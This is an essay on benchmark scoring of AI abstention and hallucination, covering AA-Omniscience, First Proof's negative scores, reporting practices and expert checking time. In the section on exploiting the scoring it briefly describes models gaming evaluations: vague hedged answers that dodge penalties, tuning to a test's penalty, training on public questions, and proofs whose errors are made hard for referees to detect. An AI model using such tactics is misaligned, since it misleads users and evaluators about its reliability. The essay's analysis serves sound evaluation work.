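Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, released AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An AI agent based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. For example, it narrowed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law by specifying that the Privy Council decided the case in 2020.

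Models answer from memory, without a search engine or other tools. The prompt includes an instruction to say so if they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compares each response with the reference answer. If the reference is 24.8, then "24.8" is right, "28.0" is wrong and "25" is partially correct. If a model responds that it would need to check a table, that counts as declining.

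A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the implied threshold is 50%. Partially correct answers and abstentions earn nothing. With c right answers, i wrong ones, p partially correct ones and a abstentions, Jackson and colleagues define the index as

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + i + p + a).

It runs from −100 to 100, and a score of zero means equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They also report a hallucination rate:

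hallucination rate = i / (i + p + a).

The denominator is the number of questions the model didn't get right, so the rate differs from both risk and the share of all questions answered wrongly. Two invented models, each given 100 questions, show how misleading the rate can be on its own.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Risk | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | – | 0 |
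| Model B | 80 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 11% | 70 |
| Model B after more training | 90 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 10% | 80 |

Model A has a hallucination rate of zero because it never answers. Model B is far more useful, but its rate is 50% because it gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it didn't get right. The last row shows Model B after its developers taught it the answers to the ten questions it used to decline. It makes the same ten errors as before, but its hallucination rate has doubled to 100% because it no longer declines any questions.

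Declining at random also lowers the hallucination rate. A model that gets 50 questions right and 50 wrong has a rate of 100%. If it withheld half of its answers at random, it would have about 25 right and 25 wrong, so its rate would fall to 33% while its index stayed at zero.

The index has a similar weakness for models that are usually wrong. A model with 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones scores −20, and withholding half of its answers at random would raise that to about −10. A negative score may therefore improve just because the model answers less often.

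### Results at launch and since

Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested at launch scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. The table gives the reported accuracy and hallucination rate of four models. The other columns are calculated from these two, and the risk column leaves out partially correct answers.

| Model (November 2025) | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Index | Risk |
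|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 5 | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 0 | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model at launch, less than a third of GPT-5's. But an answer from Haiku was about as likely to be wrong as one from GPT-5. Haiku gave far fewer wrong answers mainly because it answered far fewer questions.

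The order of these two models also depends on the penalty. Haiku has the better index, but GPT-5 would score higher if the penalty for an error were less than about 0.83 points. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might use a penalty of 0.5, partly because a model that declined every question would have ranked so high. With that penalty, GPT-5 would score about 14 and Haiku about 5.

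In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it than on the original even though the models haven't changed, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led in December 2026 with an index of 67 and answered 79% of the questions correctly. The difference between the two figures is the share it got wrong, about 12%. A model that declined every question would still score zero, which is now far below the top score.

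Fable's hallucination rate is about 57%, because it gave wrong answers to roughly 12 of every 21 questions it didn't get right. Only about 13% of its answers marked either right or wrong were wrong, so the hallucination rate alone could mislead readers into thinking that it invented most of its answers.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B came next, at 8%. Judging by its name, it has only 1.7 billion parameters, too few to store many specialized facts, so it presumably declined most of the questions.

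News reports can easily misread the hallucination rate as a share of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's 4.2% rate applies only to questions it didn't get right, but Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, describes the model as hallucinating 4.2% of the time. Voss also reports that Carbon had the lowest rate among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. At 45% accuracy, a 4.2% hallucination rate would mean wrong answers to about 2.3% of all questions, and a smaller share if Carbon's accuracy was higher. Setting a minimum accuracy before ranking models by hallucination rate is sensible because it excludes models that score well by answering very little.

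Whether Carbon or Fable is the better choice depends on how much an error matters. Carbon's index can't be much above 64, the third-highest index on the leaderboard, so it got at most about 66% of the questions right. If its accuracy was between 45% and 66%, it would start to outscore Fable when the penalty for a wrong answer reached somewhere between 1.2 and 3.5. Fable therefore suits a user who can easily check the answers, and Carbon may be better for one who can't.

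### Negative scores in First Proof's third round

A program can compare a short answer with a reference, but an expert may need days to judge a proof. Harvard FAS reports that after the first round of First Proof, the organizers found some AI solutions nearly impossible to check. In the second round, the lowest of the four grades was a rejection, so a system lost nothing by submitting a bad proof instead of leaving the problem blank. The third round, in October 2026, introduced negative scores to encourage systems to return nothing rather than a wrong proof.

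The First Proof organizers chose ten problems whose solutions were unpublished and at most 12 pages long. They ran five systems themselves, giving each 24 hours and one attempt per question, with no human help. About thirty experts graded the solutions. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes the refereeing as double blind, so the experts didn't know which system had written a solution.

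Two or three referees scored the correctness of each submission from −1 to 1, and the organizers averaged their scores. An average of 0.5 or more counted as correct, and a blank scored zero. If one referee gave a proof 1 and another gave it −1, the average would also be zero. The referees scored exposition and attribution of earlier work separately, so a badly written proof could still count as correct.

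If every proof scored either 1 or −1, a system should submit one only when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. Scores in between lower the threshold. Suppose a proof has a 40% chance of scoring 1 and, if flawed, would still contain enough good mathematics to score −0.5. Submitting it earns 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1 on average, slightly more than the 0 for leaving the problem blank.

Partial results need care on such a scale. If a system openly proves only one case of a theorem and receives the same −1 as a false proof of the whole theorem, it has no reason to admit the gap. Scoring an admitted partial result as zero removes the penalty for honesty without counting the problem as solved. Some studies give more credit. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that its own harness, Ansatz, passed all ten problems of the second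 round, but one pass was for a partial result.

The systems in the third round were quite different from one another:

- GPT-6 Astra ran on its own at its highest reasoning setting.
- ProofCouncil, from an academic team, combined GPT-6 Astra with models from Anthropic and Google.
- MerLean, another academic harness, used GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.
- Siege, from Anthropic, used Claude Opus 5.5.
- Humanize used Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download and run it.

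The table counts a submission as wrong if its average correctness score was below 0.5.

| System | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 | 70% |
| MerLean | 4 | 6 | 0 | 40% |
| Siege | 3 | 2 | 5 | 60% |
| Humanize | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

First Proof reports that GPT-6 Astra cost $36 for all ten problems and ProofCouncil cost $1,888. That is about $5 per correct solution for GPT-6 Astra and $210 for ProofCouncil. ProofCouncil's two additional correct solutions cost about $926 each, which could be worthwhile for an important lemma but not for routine work. Humanize cost about $2,000 and solved none of the problems.

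More computation didn't always help. MerLean solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra alone, although it could call the same model. ProofCouncil failed only on a problem about geodesic boundaries, where GPT-6 Astra's solution scored 0.67. Together, ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra solved all ten problems.

Correct solutions could still be hard to use. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition. The referees found the citations adequate in seven of its ten solutions, compared with four of GPT-6 Astra's. A user who needs a readable, properly sourced proof would therefore count fewer successes than the table shows.

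### What Siege's five blanks show

Siege left Problems 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10 blank. ProofCouncil solved four of these and GPT-6 Astra solved the other, on geodesic boundaries, so all five were within reach of AI at the time. Siege's own drafts may have been wrong, so leaving the problems blank did not necessarily lose it five right answers.

ProofCouncil also solved all five of the problems that Siege attempted, while Siege solved three. Siege therefore does worse even at the same coverage. But ProofCouncil could use several models, so its advantage may come entirely from writing better proofs.

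To find out whether declining helped Siege, one would need to know how it would have done on the five blanks. Suppose it had answered them and gotten k right. With a penalty of 1, its total would have been

(3 + k) − (2 + 5 − k) = 2k − 4.

Siege's actual total under this rule is 3 − 2 = 1. Declining raised this total if Siege would have solved two or fewer of the five problems it declined, and lowered it otherwise. If it had declined problems at random, we would expect it to have solved about three of the five, the same rate as on the problems it attempted. The organizers published the system logs, so if these include Siege's rejected drafts, experts could grade them to find out whether declining helped.

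The gap between Siege's conditional accuracy of 60% and GPT-6 Astra's 70% is extremely weak evidence of a real difference. Siege succeeded in three of five attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95%. Astra succeeded in seven of ten, which gives an interval of about 35% to 93%. If referees had passed one of Siege's two failed proofs, its conditional accuracy would have been 80%. Reliably detecting a true difference between 60% and 70% would take about 350 answers from each system. Siege would have to face about 700 problems to give that many answers if it kept declining half of them.

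A larger test of the same systems wouldn't isolate the effect of abstention. Siege and GPT-6 Astra use different base models, and a weaker model that judges its own answers very well could easily have lower conditional accuracy than a stronger one that never declines. GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean also had web search, while the other two systems didn't. A fair experiment would run Siege twice on the same problems with the same tools, allowing it to decline in one run and requiring an answer in the other.

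### The ranking under different penalties

Readers can use the counts of correct and wrong solutions to recompute the ranking for users who care more or less about errors. In the table below, a correct solution earns 1 point, a blank earns zero, and a wrong solution loses points equal to the penalty. The last row shows a hypothetical system that leaves every problem blank.

| System | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
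|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 4 | −2 |
| MerLean | 4 | −2 | −14 |
| Siege | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| Humanize | 0 | −10 | −30 |
| Ten blanks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ProofCouncil stays in first place throughout. Siege ranks below MerLean when errors carry no penalty, but overtakes it once the penalty exceeds a quarter of a point. Siege would overtake GPT-6 Astra only at a penalty above 4, when both would have negative totals.

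No penalty makes Siege, the only system that declined anything, the best of these choices. GPT-6 Astra scores higher than Siege at any penalty below 4, and leaving all ten problems blank scores higher than Siege at any penalty above 1.5. On these results, someone worried about wrong proofs would do better with ProofCouncil or, if the penalty were above 9, with no system at all. This conclusion is based on ten problems and could easily change on another ten.

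These totals are simpler than the organizers' scores, which also distinguish a nearly correct proof from a hopeless one. Siege received the full score of 1 on two problems and at least 0.5 on a third, so its mean score is between 0.05 and 0.40, depending on the scores of its two failed attempts. ProofCouncil's mean is at least 0.45, so it ranks above Siege on the original scale too. GPT-6 Astra's mean could be from about 0.17 to 0.82, so we can't tell from the counts whether it beats Siege on that scale.

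### How a system can exploit the scoring

A system that submitted ten blanks would have beaten MerLean and Humanize with a penalty of 1, and come second with a penalty of 3. This can be reasonable, since a mathematician who has to check ten flawed proofs would have been better off with none. But readers might take the blank system's second place as a sign of mathematical ability. Publishing the number of right answers next to the net score prevents that mistake.

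A model can also avoid the penalty by giving a vague answer. In AA-Omniscience, answering "25" when the correct answer is 24.8 earns zero, the same as declining, and results in a lower hallucination rate than a wrong answer would. In one example from the grading instructions, the model answers that it doesn't know who proposed a philosophical thought experiment, but that it could have been either of two people. One of the names is correct, and the response counts as declining. That seems reasonable, since the answer includes the uncertainty. But a model could learn to hedge this way whenever it is unsure, leaving users to decide which name to believe.

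Developers can also tune a model to the test's penalty. If a model has a 55% chance of being right and the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, answering scores an average of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 points. For a user whose real penalty is 3, the same answer scores an average of 0.55 − 3 × 0.45 = −0.80, so that user would be better off if the model declined. Tuning would then raise the test score but give this user worse results. Testing at several penalties would make such tuning less effective.

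Training on the test questions is an older form of cheating. Artificial Analysis publishes a tenth of the AA-Omniscience questions and keeps the rest private. When it compared 86 models on the public and private questions of version 1.1, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. This suggests that developers hadn't trained their models heavily on the public questions, or that doing so hadn't helped much.

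Proofs allow a subtler form of gaming, because the penalty applies only when a referee notices the error. Suppose a wrong proof has a probability m of fooling the referees and receiving full marks, and the penalty is 1. A proof with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p + (1 − p)m − (1 − p)(1 − m).

The expected score for submitting a proof is above zero when p, the probability that the proof is correct, exceeds (1 − 2m)/(2 − 2m), where m is the share of errors that referees miss. If referees catch every error, the threshold is 50%. If they miss one in five, it falls to 37.5%, and if they miss half, it falls to zero, so submitting any proof is worthwhile. A developer can therefore gain as much from making errors hard to find as from removing them. Agents that keep rewriting a proof until its reviewers stop objecting may produce hard-to-find errors without anyone intending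 it.

A wrong proof is less likely to escape the penalty when several expert referees check it, although experts also miss errors. It is much more likely to escape when the system grades itself. In one test of Ansatz on the second-round problems, agents reviewed their own intermediate results and rejected only 3 of 831, so a penalty based on their verdicts would almost never have applied. A fresh verifier then rejected 20 of 206 results that the agents had accepted. The researchers chose many of those 206 deliberately, so the true error rate may differ.

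### Whether a known penalty changes behavior

A penalty can affect a system through its developers or through how the model responds to the instructions. The effect on developers is easier to see. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that generates 128 proofs for each Olympiad mathematics problem and checks each distinct proof 64 times. It accepts a proof only if at least 60 of those checks produce a verdict and every verdict is "correct". If no proof passes, the system tries to improve the best ones for up to seven more rounds.

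The system is extremely strict about what it accepts, yet it never declines. If no proof has passed after the last round, it submits its highest-ranked one anyway. This makes sense under Olympiad-style grading, which gives each solution 0 to 7 points, so a wrong proof scores no worse than no proof. If wrong proofs carried a large enough penalty, the developers could have the system return nothing instead by changing one rule, without retraining the model.

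The researchers already report how this choice affects the score. One score counts only accepted proofs and gives zero for every other problem, while the final score also includes the best unaccepted proofs. If other developers reported both scores, readers could see how many points come from proofs that the system's own checker had rejected.

First Proof's negative scores had less visible effect. Four of the five systems still submitted an answer to every problem. For ProofCouncil, that was clearly the right policy, since nine of its ten answers were correct. Humanize also submitted all ten, and every one contained major errors. Either its developers hadn't built in a way to decline, or its checks didn't catch the errors. Siege left five problems blank, but nobody ran it under the old scoring, so it might have done the same without the penalty.

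The AA-Omniscience prompt warns models against wrong answers without stating how many points each one loses. At launch, the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions and every other model attempted at least 65%, although none got more than 39% right. Under this warning, a model could reasonably use a confidence threshold of 50% or 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the prompt, which would remove this ambiguity.

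However, stating the number may not be enough, because some models hardly reacted to stated penalties in the experiments described earlier. A model may misjudge its chances of being right, or fail to apply the stated rule to its estimate.

The lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell from 26% at launch to 4% in December 2026. The questions have changed, but the drop is large enough to suggest that some newer models are much more willing to decline. It isn't clear how much of this is due to the test, since developers may also have responded to customer complaints about invented answers or to other tests with similar penalties. Claude Fable 5.2 reached first place differently, with the highest accuracy and a hallucination rate above that of several models from 2025, so a penalty of 1 evidently allows both strategies.

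## Reporting abstention rates

If a 100-question test gives one point for each right answer and deducts one for each wrong answer, a model that gets 60 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 scores 50. So does a model that gets 50 right and declines the rest. A report should therefore give the number of right, wrong and declined answers along with the score, and enough detail about the test for readers to interpret them.

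| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every problem the system tried, from a list fixed before the run | Coverage and overall accuracy depend on the full number of problems |
| Counts of right, wrong and declined answers | Readers can work out the other measures and apply their own penalty |
| Separate counts of explicit declines, time-outs, technical failures and safety refusals | Only an explicit decline reflects the system's judgment of its own answer |
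| Answers that are ungraded or disputed | Readers may otherwise assume that they are right |
| Attempts per problem, and who chose among them | Picking the best attempt raises the score, and most users can't pick as well as an expert |
| The threshold or penalty in the prompt, word for word | The same model declines more often when the prompt warns it about errors |
| Accuracy when the system must answer everything | This gives a rough measure of the right answers lost by declining |
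| Who graded the answers, and by what standard | A stricter standard raises every system's risk |
| Time limit, cost, tools and human help | More of any of these can raise the score |

Making the model answer every short question takes only one more run. For proofs, experts can instead grade a random sample of the drafts the model withheld.

Ungraded answers are common in mathematics. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, notes that problem websites such as the Erdős database already hold dozens of AI-generated proofs. No expert has volunteered to check a substantial number of them, and some of their submitters say they aren't qualified to. A report would overstate the success rate if it counted the unchecked proofs as correct, and would probably understate it if it counted them as wrong.

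### "Solved six of ten" as a full report

DeepMind's headline result from the first round of First Proof was that Aletheia solved six of the ten problems. The table gives the results for each version, using the expert verdicts that Feng and colleagues collected.

| | Version A | Version B | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Right | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Wrong, inadequate or misread | 2 | 1 | 0 |
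| No answer | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Proofs withheld by the final AI check (included in "No answer") | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Attempts per problem | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Who chose between attempts | – | – | The researchers |
| Penalty stated in the question | None | None | None |
| Accuracy when forced to answer | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Coverage | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Conditional accuracy | 67% | 83% | 100% |
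| 95% interval for conditional accuracy | 30–90% | 44–97% | – |
| Overall accuracy | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 95% interval for overall accuracy | 17–69% | 24–76% | – |

The right-hand column has no wrong answers because the researchers set them aside when they chose between the two versions. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that using experts to select a solution can give a potentially huge advantage that has little to do with the AI's capability.

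The "No answer" row counts both explicit declines and time-outs. If all four of version A's missing answers were time-outs, they would not be evidence that it recognized its own failures. A full report should also note the dispute over version B's proof of Problem 8.

A clerical error also affected version A. The researchers emailed their solutions to First Proof's organizers less than an hour before the deadline, to prove they hadn't seen the official ones. They mislabeled version B's solution to Problem 10 as version A's and left out version A's own. Under a strict reading of the deadline, version A submitted five solutions, of which three were right. The table counts the sixth because version A did produce it, but a competition might reasonably exclude it.

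The intervals in the table use Wilson's method, which suits small samples. If k of n answers are right and p = k/n, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For version B's five right answers out of six, this gives (0.833 + 0.320 ± 0.438)/1.640, or about 44% to 97%. The simpler formula p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n) would give 54% to 113%, which is impossible at the upper end. The more cautious exact method, used for Siege and GPT-6 Astra above, gives 36% to almost 100%. A report should state which method it uses, since the choice changes the lower limit by eight points here.

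The intervals for the two versions overlap so much that the results provide hardly any evidence that version B is more reliable. Narrowing version B's interval to about ten points on either side would take roughly 55 answers, or 90 problems at the same coverage. Even then, the interval would apply only to problems like those in the test. First Proof's organizers took the questions from their own research, so the questions aren't a random sample of research mathematics.

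### Failures missing from the count

The First Proof table is possible because everyone knows that there were ten problems. Many announcements of AI results in mathematics don't say how many problems were tried. Tao's essay on how mathematicians should respond to AI, based on a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, includes a short passage on AI's capabilities. In it, he complains that most of the evidence comes from uncontrolled conditions and that "successes are announced and failures are not". Developers also often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the computing used and how far earlier literature already covered the problem.

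Tao had made a similar point in April, when he described the results in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Ten announced solutions could mean a success rate of 100% if the developer tried ten problems, or 1% if it tried a thousand. Aletheia produced 13 intended solutions to 700 Erdős problems, a rate of 1.9%, which readers can calculate only because DeepMind published how many problems it tried.

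Sometimes a developer mentions failures without listing them. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying, after one of the company's announcements, that the company had also tried other major problems without success. This is more candid than not mentioning the failures, but it doesn't give the total number of problems tried, which readers would need to calculate an abstention rate. It also doesn't distinguish problems the model declined to answer from those where it produced a wrong proof that someone had to catch.

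Abstention can hide failures in the same way if nobody outside the company sees the declined problems. Suppose two developers each try 100 open problems and announce 20 correct solutions:

- The first developer's system answers all 100 problems. Experts read the answers, find 80 of them wrong and publish the other 20.
- The second developer's system declines 78 problems and answers 22. Experts find two of the answers wrong and publish the other 20.

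The two announcements could be identical, and both would omit 80 failures. But a user of the first system would have to find the right answers among four times as many wrong ones, while a user of the second would get about ten right answers for every wrong one. The second developer could also announce that 91% of its system's answers were right, which would be true but would omit the 78 problems the system declined. If the developer then removed those problems from its list, the system's coverage would appear to be 100%.

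A report can prevent this by fixing the list in advance and stating what happened to each problem. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) come close in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*. They collected conjectures from recent mathematics preprints, used AI models to remove those that didn't seem to be open, and randomly sampled 200 papers, taking one conjecture from each. An OpenAI model then tried to prove or refute every conjecture, and could answer "unresolved". Unresolved conjectures went to a second model and, if necessary, a third.

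| Pass | Model | Tried | Counterexamples | Proofs | Unresolved | Approximate median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 118 | $0.97 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 92 | $0.41 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 75 | $1.71 |

The full counts show that the first pass proposed answers to 41% of the conjectures and that the three passes together raised this to 62.5%. A press release could have left out these rates and said that AI settled 125 open conjectures. The later passes could draw on the earlier attempts, so the third model's results don't show what it would have done alone.

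Jenne and colleagues had a new instance of the same model, rather than experts, review each answer. It passed 84% of the answers, which covered about 105 of the 200 conjectures. If the reviews were correct, the 95% interval for the success rate on conjectures of this kind would be about 46% to 59%, much narrower than First Proof's because the sample is larger. But model judges often accept flawed proofs, so the true rate could well be lower.

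Some of the counterexamples also work only because the conjecture omits a condition. One counterexample to a number theory conjecture was the trivial group, which has only one element, and another was a single-point graph, labeled a "literal counterexample" in the response. As with Aletheia's Erdős results, a report should count such answers separately from those that address the intended question.

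The study's design also gave the models a reason to decline, though they probably weren't told about it. Only conjectures marked "unresolved" went on to the next pass, where a stronger model tried them, so a wrong proof in the first pass ended the search. In the terms used earlier, declining was worth more than zero, and the best threshold for the first pass was higher than for a model working alone.

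Tao cites First Proof's second round as an example of a controlled test. For seven of its ten problems, at least one of the four systems received at least one passing grade. That figure has a clear denominator, but it combines the systems' best results, so a user with only one of them should expect at most seven passes, and probably fewer.

### What developers report about current models

AI companies publish a system card or model card with most major models, describing how they tested the model and what risks they found. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) includes a test on the public questions of AA-Omniscience. Anthropic graded each response as correct, incorrect or an abstention. Mythos 5.1 scored a net 0.57, meaning its share of correct answers was 57 percentage points higher than its share of incorrect ones.

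The model could have reached that score by getting 57% right and declining everything else, or by getting 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong without declining at all. Anthropic shows the actual shares only in a chart, but it states in the text that Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The difference between their net scores was within the margin of error, so Mythos 5 may be the better choice for a user whose penalty for a wrong answer is well above 1.

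*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives more complete figures for a multilingual test. The model got 12.1% of the questions wrong and was "unsure" about 55.2%. If all its other responses were right, they made up 32.7%, for a conditional accuracy of 73%. According to the summary, the model got 70.2% right on SimpleQA Verified, but that number alone doesn't show whether the other 29.8% were mostly errors or mostly abstentions.

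The table lists these results alongside the figures given earlier from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card and Artificial Analysis's December leaderboard. The ranges show the values that are possible given the published scores.

| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini (2025) | SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Multilingual test | 33% | 12% | 55% |
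| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | AA-Omniscience, public questions | 57–79% | 0–22% | 0–43% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | AA-Omniscience 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9%, including partially correct |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | AA-Omniscience 1.1 | 45–66% | 1–2% | 33–53%, including partially correct |

Only the last two rows support a fair comparison between companies. Artificial Analysis, an outside tester, gave both models the same questions and graded them the same way, so the results don't depend on how either company defines an abstention. Per 100 questions, Google's Carbon gave at least 13 fewer right answers and about 10 fewer wrong ones than Anthropic's Fable 5.2.

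Anthropic's own models are hard to compare. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates to November 9, has an index of 67 on the leaderboard, compared with 57 for Mythos 5.1 on the same scale. But the Mythos 5.1 score comes from a test that Anthropic ran itself in September, using only the public questions, before version 1.1 of the test came out. The ten-point difference could be larger or smaller on identical questions.

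OpenAI has also reported error rates per claim and per response. According to Aigazine, the system card for GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, reports that 0.8% of the model's claims were wrong and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error, on prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations. The rate per response is higher because a response usually contains several claims. If a response made ten independent claims, each with a 0.8% chance of being wrong, it would have a 7.7% chance of containing at least one error.

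Neither rate is comparable to the share of factual questions a model gets wrong. A long response with many easy claims lowers the rate per claim, and a short or evasive one can lower the rate per response. The figures of 0.8% for GPT-5.2 and 4.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon don't show that OpenAI's model was more reliable, because Carbon's figure is a share of the difficult questions it didn't get right.

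GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, declined none of the ten problems in First Proof's third round, but that result is about proofs and can't fill the gap in a table about factual questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also shows why reports should give the date of the document they cite. OpenAI published it on September 3 and revised it six days later, adding a warning that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

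### Safety refusals and substitute models

A safety system can also change abstention counts. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's classifiers screened each prompt before it reached the model. If a prompt touched on certain topics in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or AI engineering, the system either refused it or sent it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

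A refusal of this kind should have its own row in a report. A rerouted prompt is more troublesome because another model answers it. If a tester counted that answer as Fable's, the report would describe a mixture of two models. That mixture may be the right thing to measure for someone choosing a product, but it would mislead someone studying how well Fable recognizes its own errors.

Some testers also withheld private questions because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days. The model never received those questions, so a report should list them as untested rather than declined.

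Anthropic avoided most of this problem in its September card by running the AA-Omniscience test on Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer safeguards. But the public uses Fable 5.1, so the published score may not match what users get on topics screened by Fable 5.1's classifiers.

### Whether a single number is enough

One could object that nobody will read a long checklist, since buyers want to rank models and journalists want a figure for the headline. A developer that publishes nine items may find that readers quote only one, and not always correctly. For example, InfoQ (2026) reported that experts judged "6 of the 10 proposed solutions" by Aletheia publishable after minor revisions. In fact, Aletheia's two versions proposed 12 solutions to six problems, and nine of the 12 were right. The article also said that Aletheia gave no solution to four problems, which contradicts its figure of ten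 proposed solutions.

A model's ranking can also depend on which metric the writer reports. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy but fifteenth for avoiding hallucinations. The size of an improvement depends on the baseline. Aigazine says GPT-5.2 reduces hallucinations by roughly 30 to 40%, but in its figures, wrong claims fell by 27% relative to GPT-5 and 47% relative to GPT-5.1.

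A single number can still summarize the results if the penalty for wrong answers is reported with it. At a penalty of 1, version A of Aletheia scored 2 out of 10 in the first round of First Proof, and version B scored 4. At a penalty of 3, version A scored −2 and version B scored 2. A user for whom one wrong proof cancels out three right ones would therefore have done better with no answers than with version A's. A headline can report "net score 2 out of 10 at a penalty of 3", and readers who disagree with the penalty can calculate their own score if the counts of right and wrong answers are printed underneath.

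People would still argue over the standard penalty, and any choice would favor some systems. Tao warns of a related problem, Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Reporting the score at two very different penalties, such as 1 and 9, gives developers less reason to tune their models to either one and adds only one column. A developer that reports only one score should at least state the penalty and the coverage, because otherwise a cautious system and a weak one can look the same.

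## Deciding whether reliability or capability limits AI use in research

In their report on the first round of First Proof, Feng and colleagues call reliability "the primary bottleneck to scaling up AI assistance on research mathematics", because experts have so little time to check proofs. They suspect that many researchers would accept fewer solved problems in exchange for higher accuracy, and they built their AI system, Aletheia, for that reason.

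They cite no survey or usage data to support that suspicion, and there is little other evidence of what researchers prefer. The clearest testimony comes from the number theorist Kontorovich, who writes in *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) that he would happily use an AI that produced ten papers a year with machine-checked proofs, but wouldn't rely on one that produced 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct.

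Other mathematicians have benefited from output that was mostly wrong or useless. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that a colleague of Nikhil Srivastava, one of First Proof's organizers, used AI to generate 100 research questions over a few months and found one that was really good. An expert can dismiss a dull question quickly. Marc Lackenby's result about finite groups began with a proof that the AI system itself had marked as incorrect, but Lackenby saw how to fill the gap. A researcher's tolerance for errors probably depends on how long it takes to deal with each one.

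### A model of checking time

Suppose a group of mathematicians has 100 problems and needs ten hours to check each answer. One system answers every problem and gets 50% right. Another declines 40 problems and gets 82% of the other 60 right. The table shows how many right answers the group would confirm on average if it checked the answers in random order without mistakes.

| Hours available | System that answers everything | System that declines 40 problems |
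|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15 | 25 |
| 600 | 30 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 49 |

With 300 hours, the group can read only 30 answers from either system, so it does better with the one whose answers are more often right. If it has 1,000 hours, it can read every answer, and it does better with the system that answers everything, because that system solves more problems. That system moves ahead only after 984 hours, and by less than one answer.

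More generally, let N be the number of problems, c the coverage and a the conditional accuracy. A group with T hours that spends h hours on each check can read T/h answers, and the system supplies cN of them. So the group confirms

a × min(T/h, cN)

right answers. Reliability is the limit when T/h is less than cN. The group then confirms aT/h right answers, and extra coverage adds nothing. Capability is the limit when T/h is greater than cN, because the group runs out of answers before it runs out of time. It then confirms caN right answers, which is the overall accuracy times the number of problems.

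When reliability is the limit, expert time is scarce, and faster checking helps as much as fewer errors. Raising conditional accuracy from 50% can at most double the number of right answers the group confirms. With 300 hours and ten hours per check, the group can read 30 of the 100 answers from the system that answers everything, and confirm 15 right ones. If each check took two hours, the group could read all 100 and confirm 50.

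The example favors the cautious system because it loses only one of 50 right answers. The filter in this report's opening example lost five. With that filter, the group would confirm at most 45 right answers, and answering everything would be the better choice after 900 hours.

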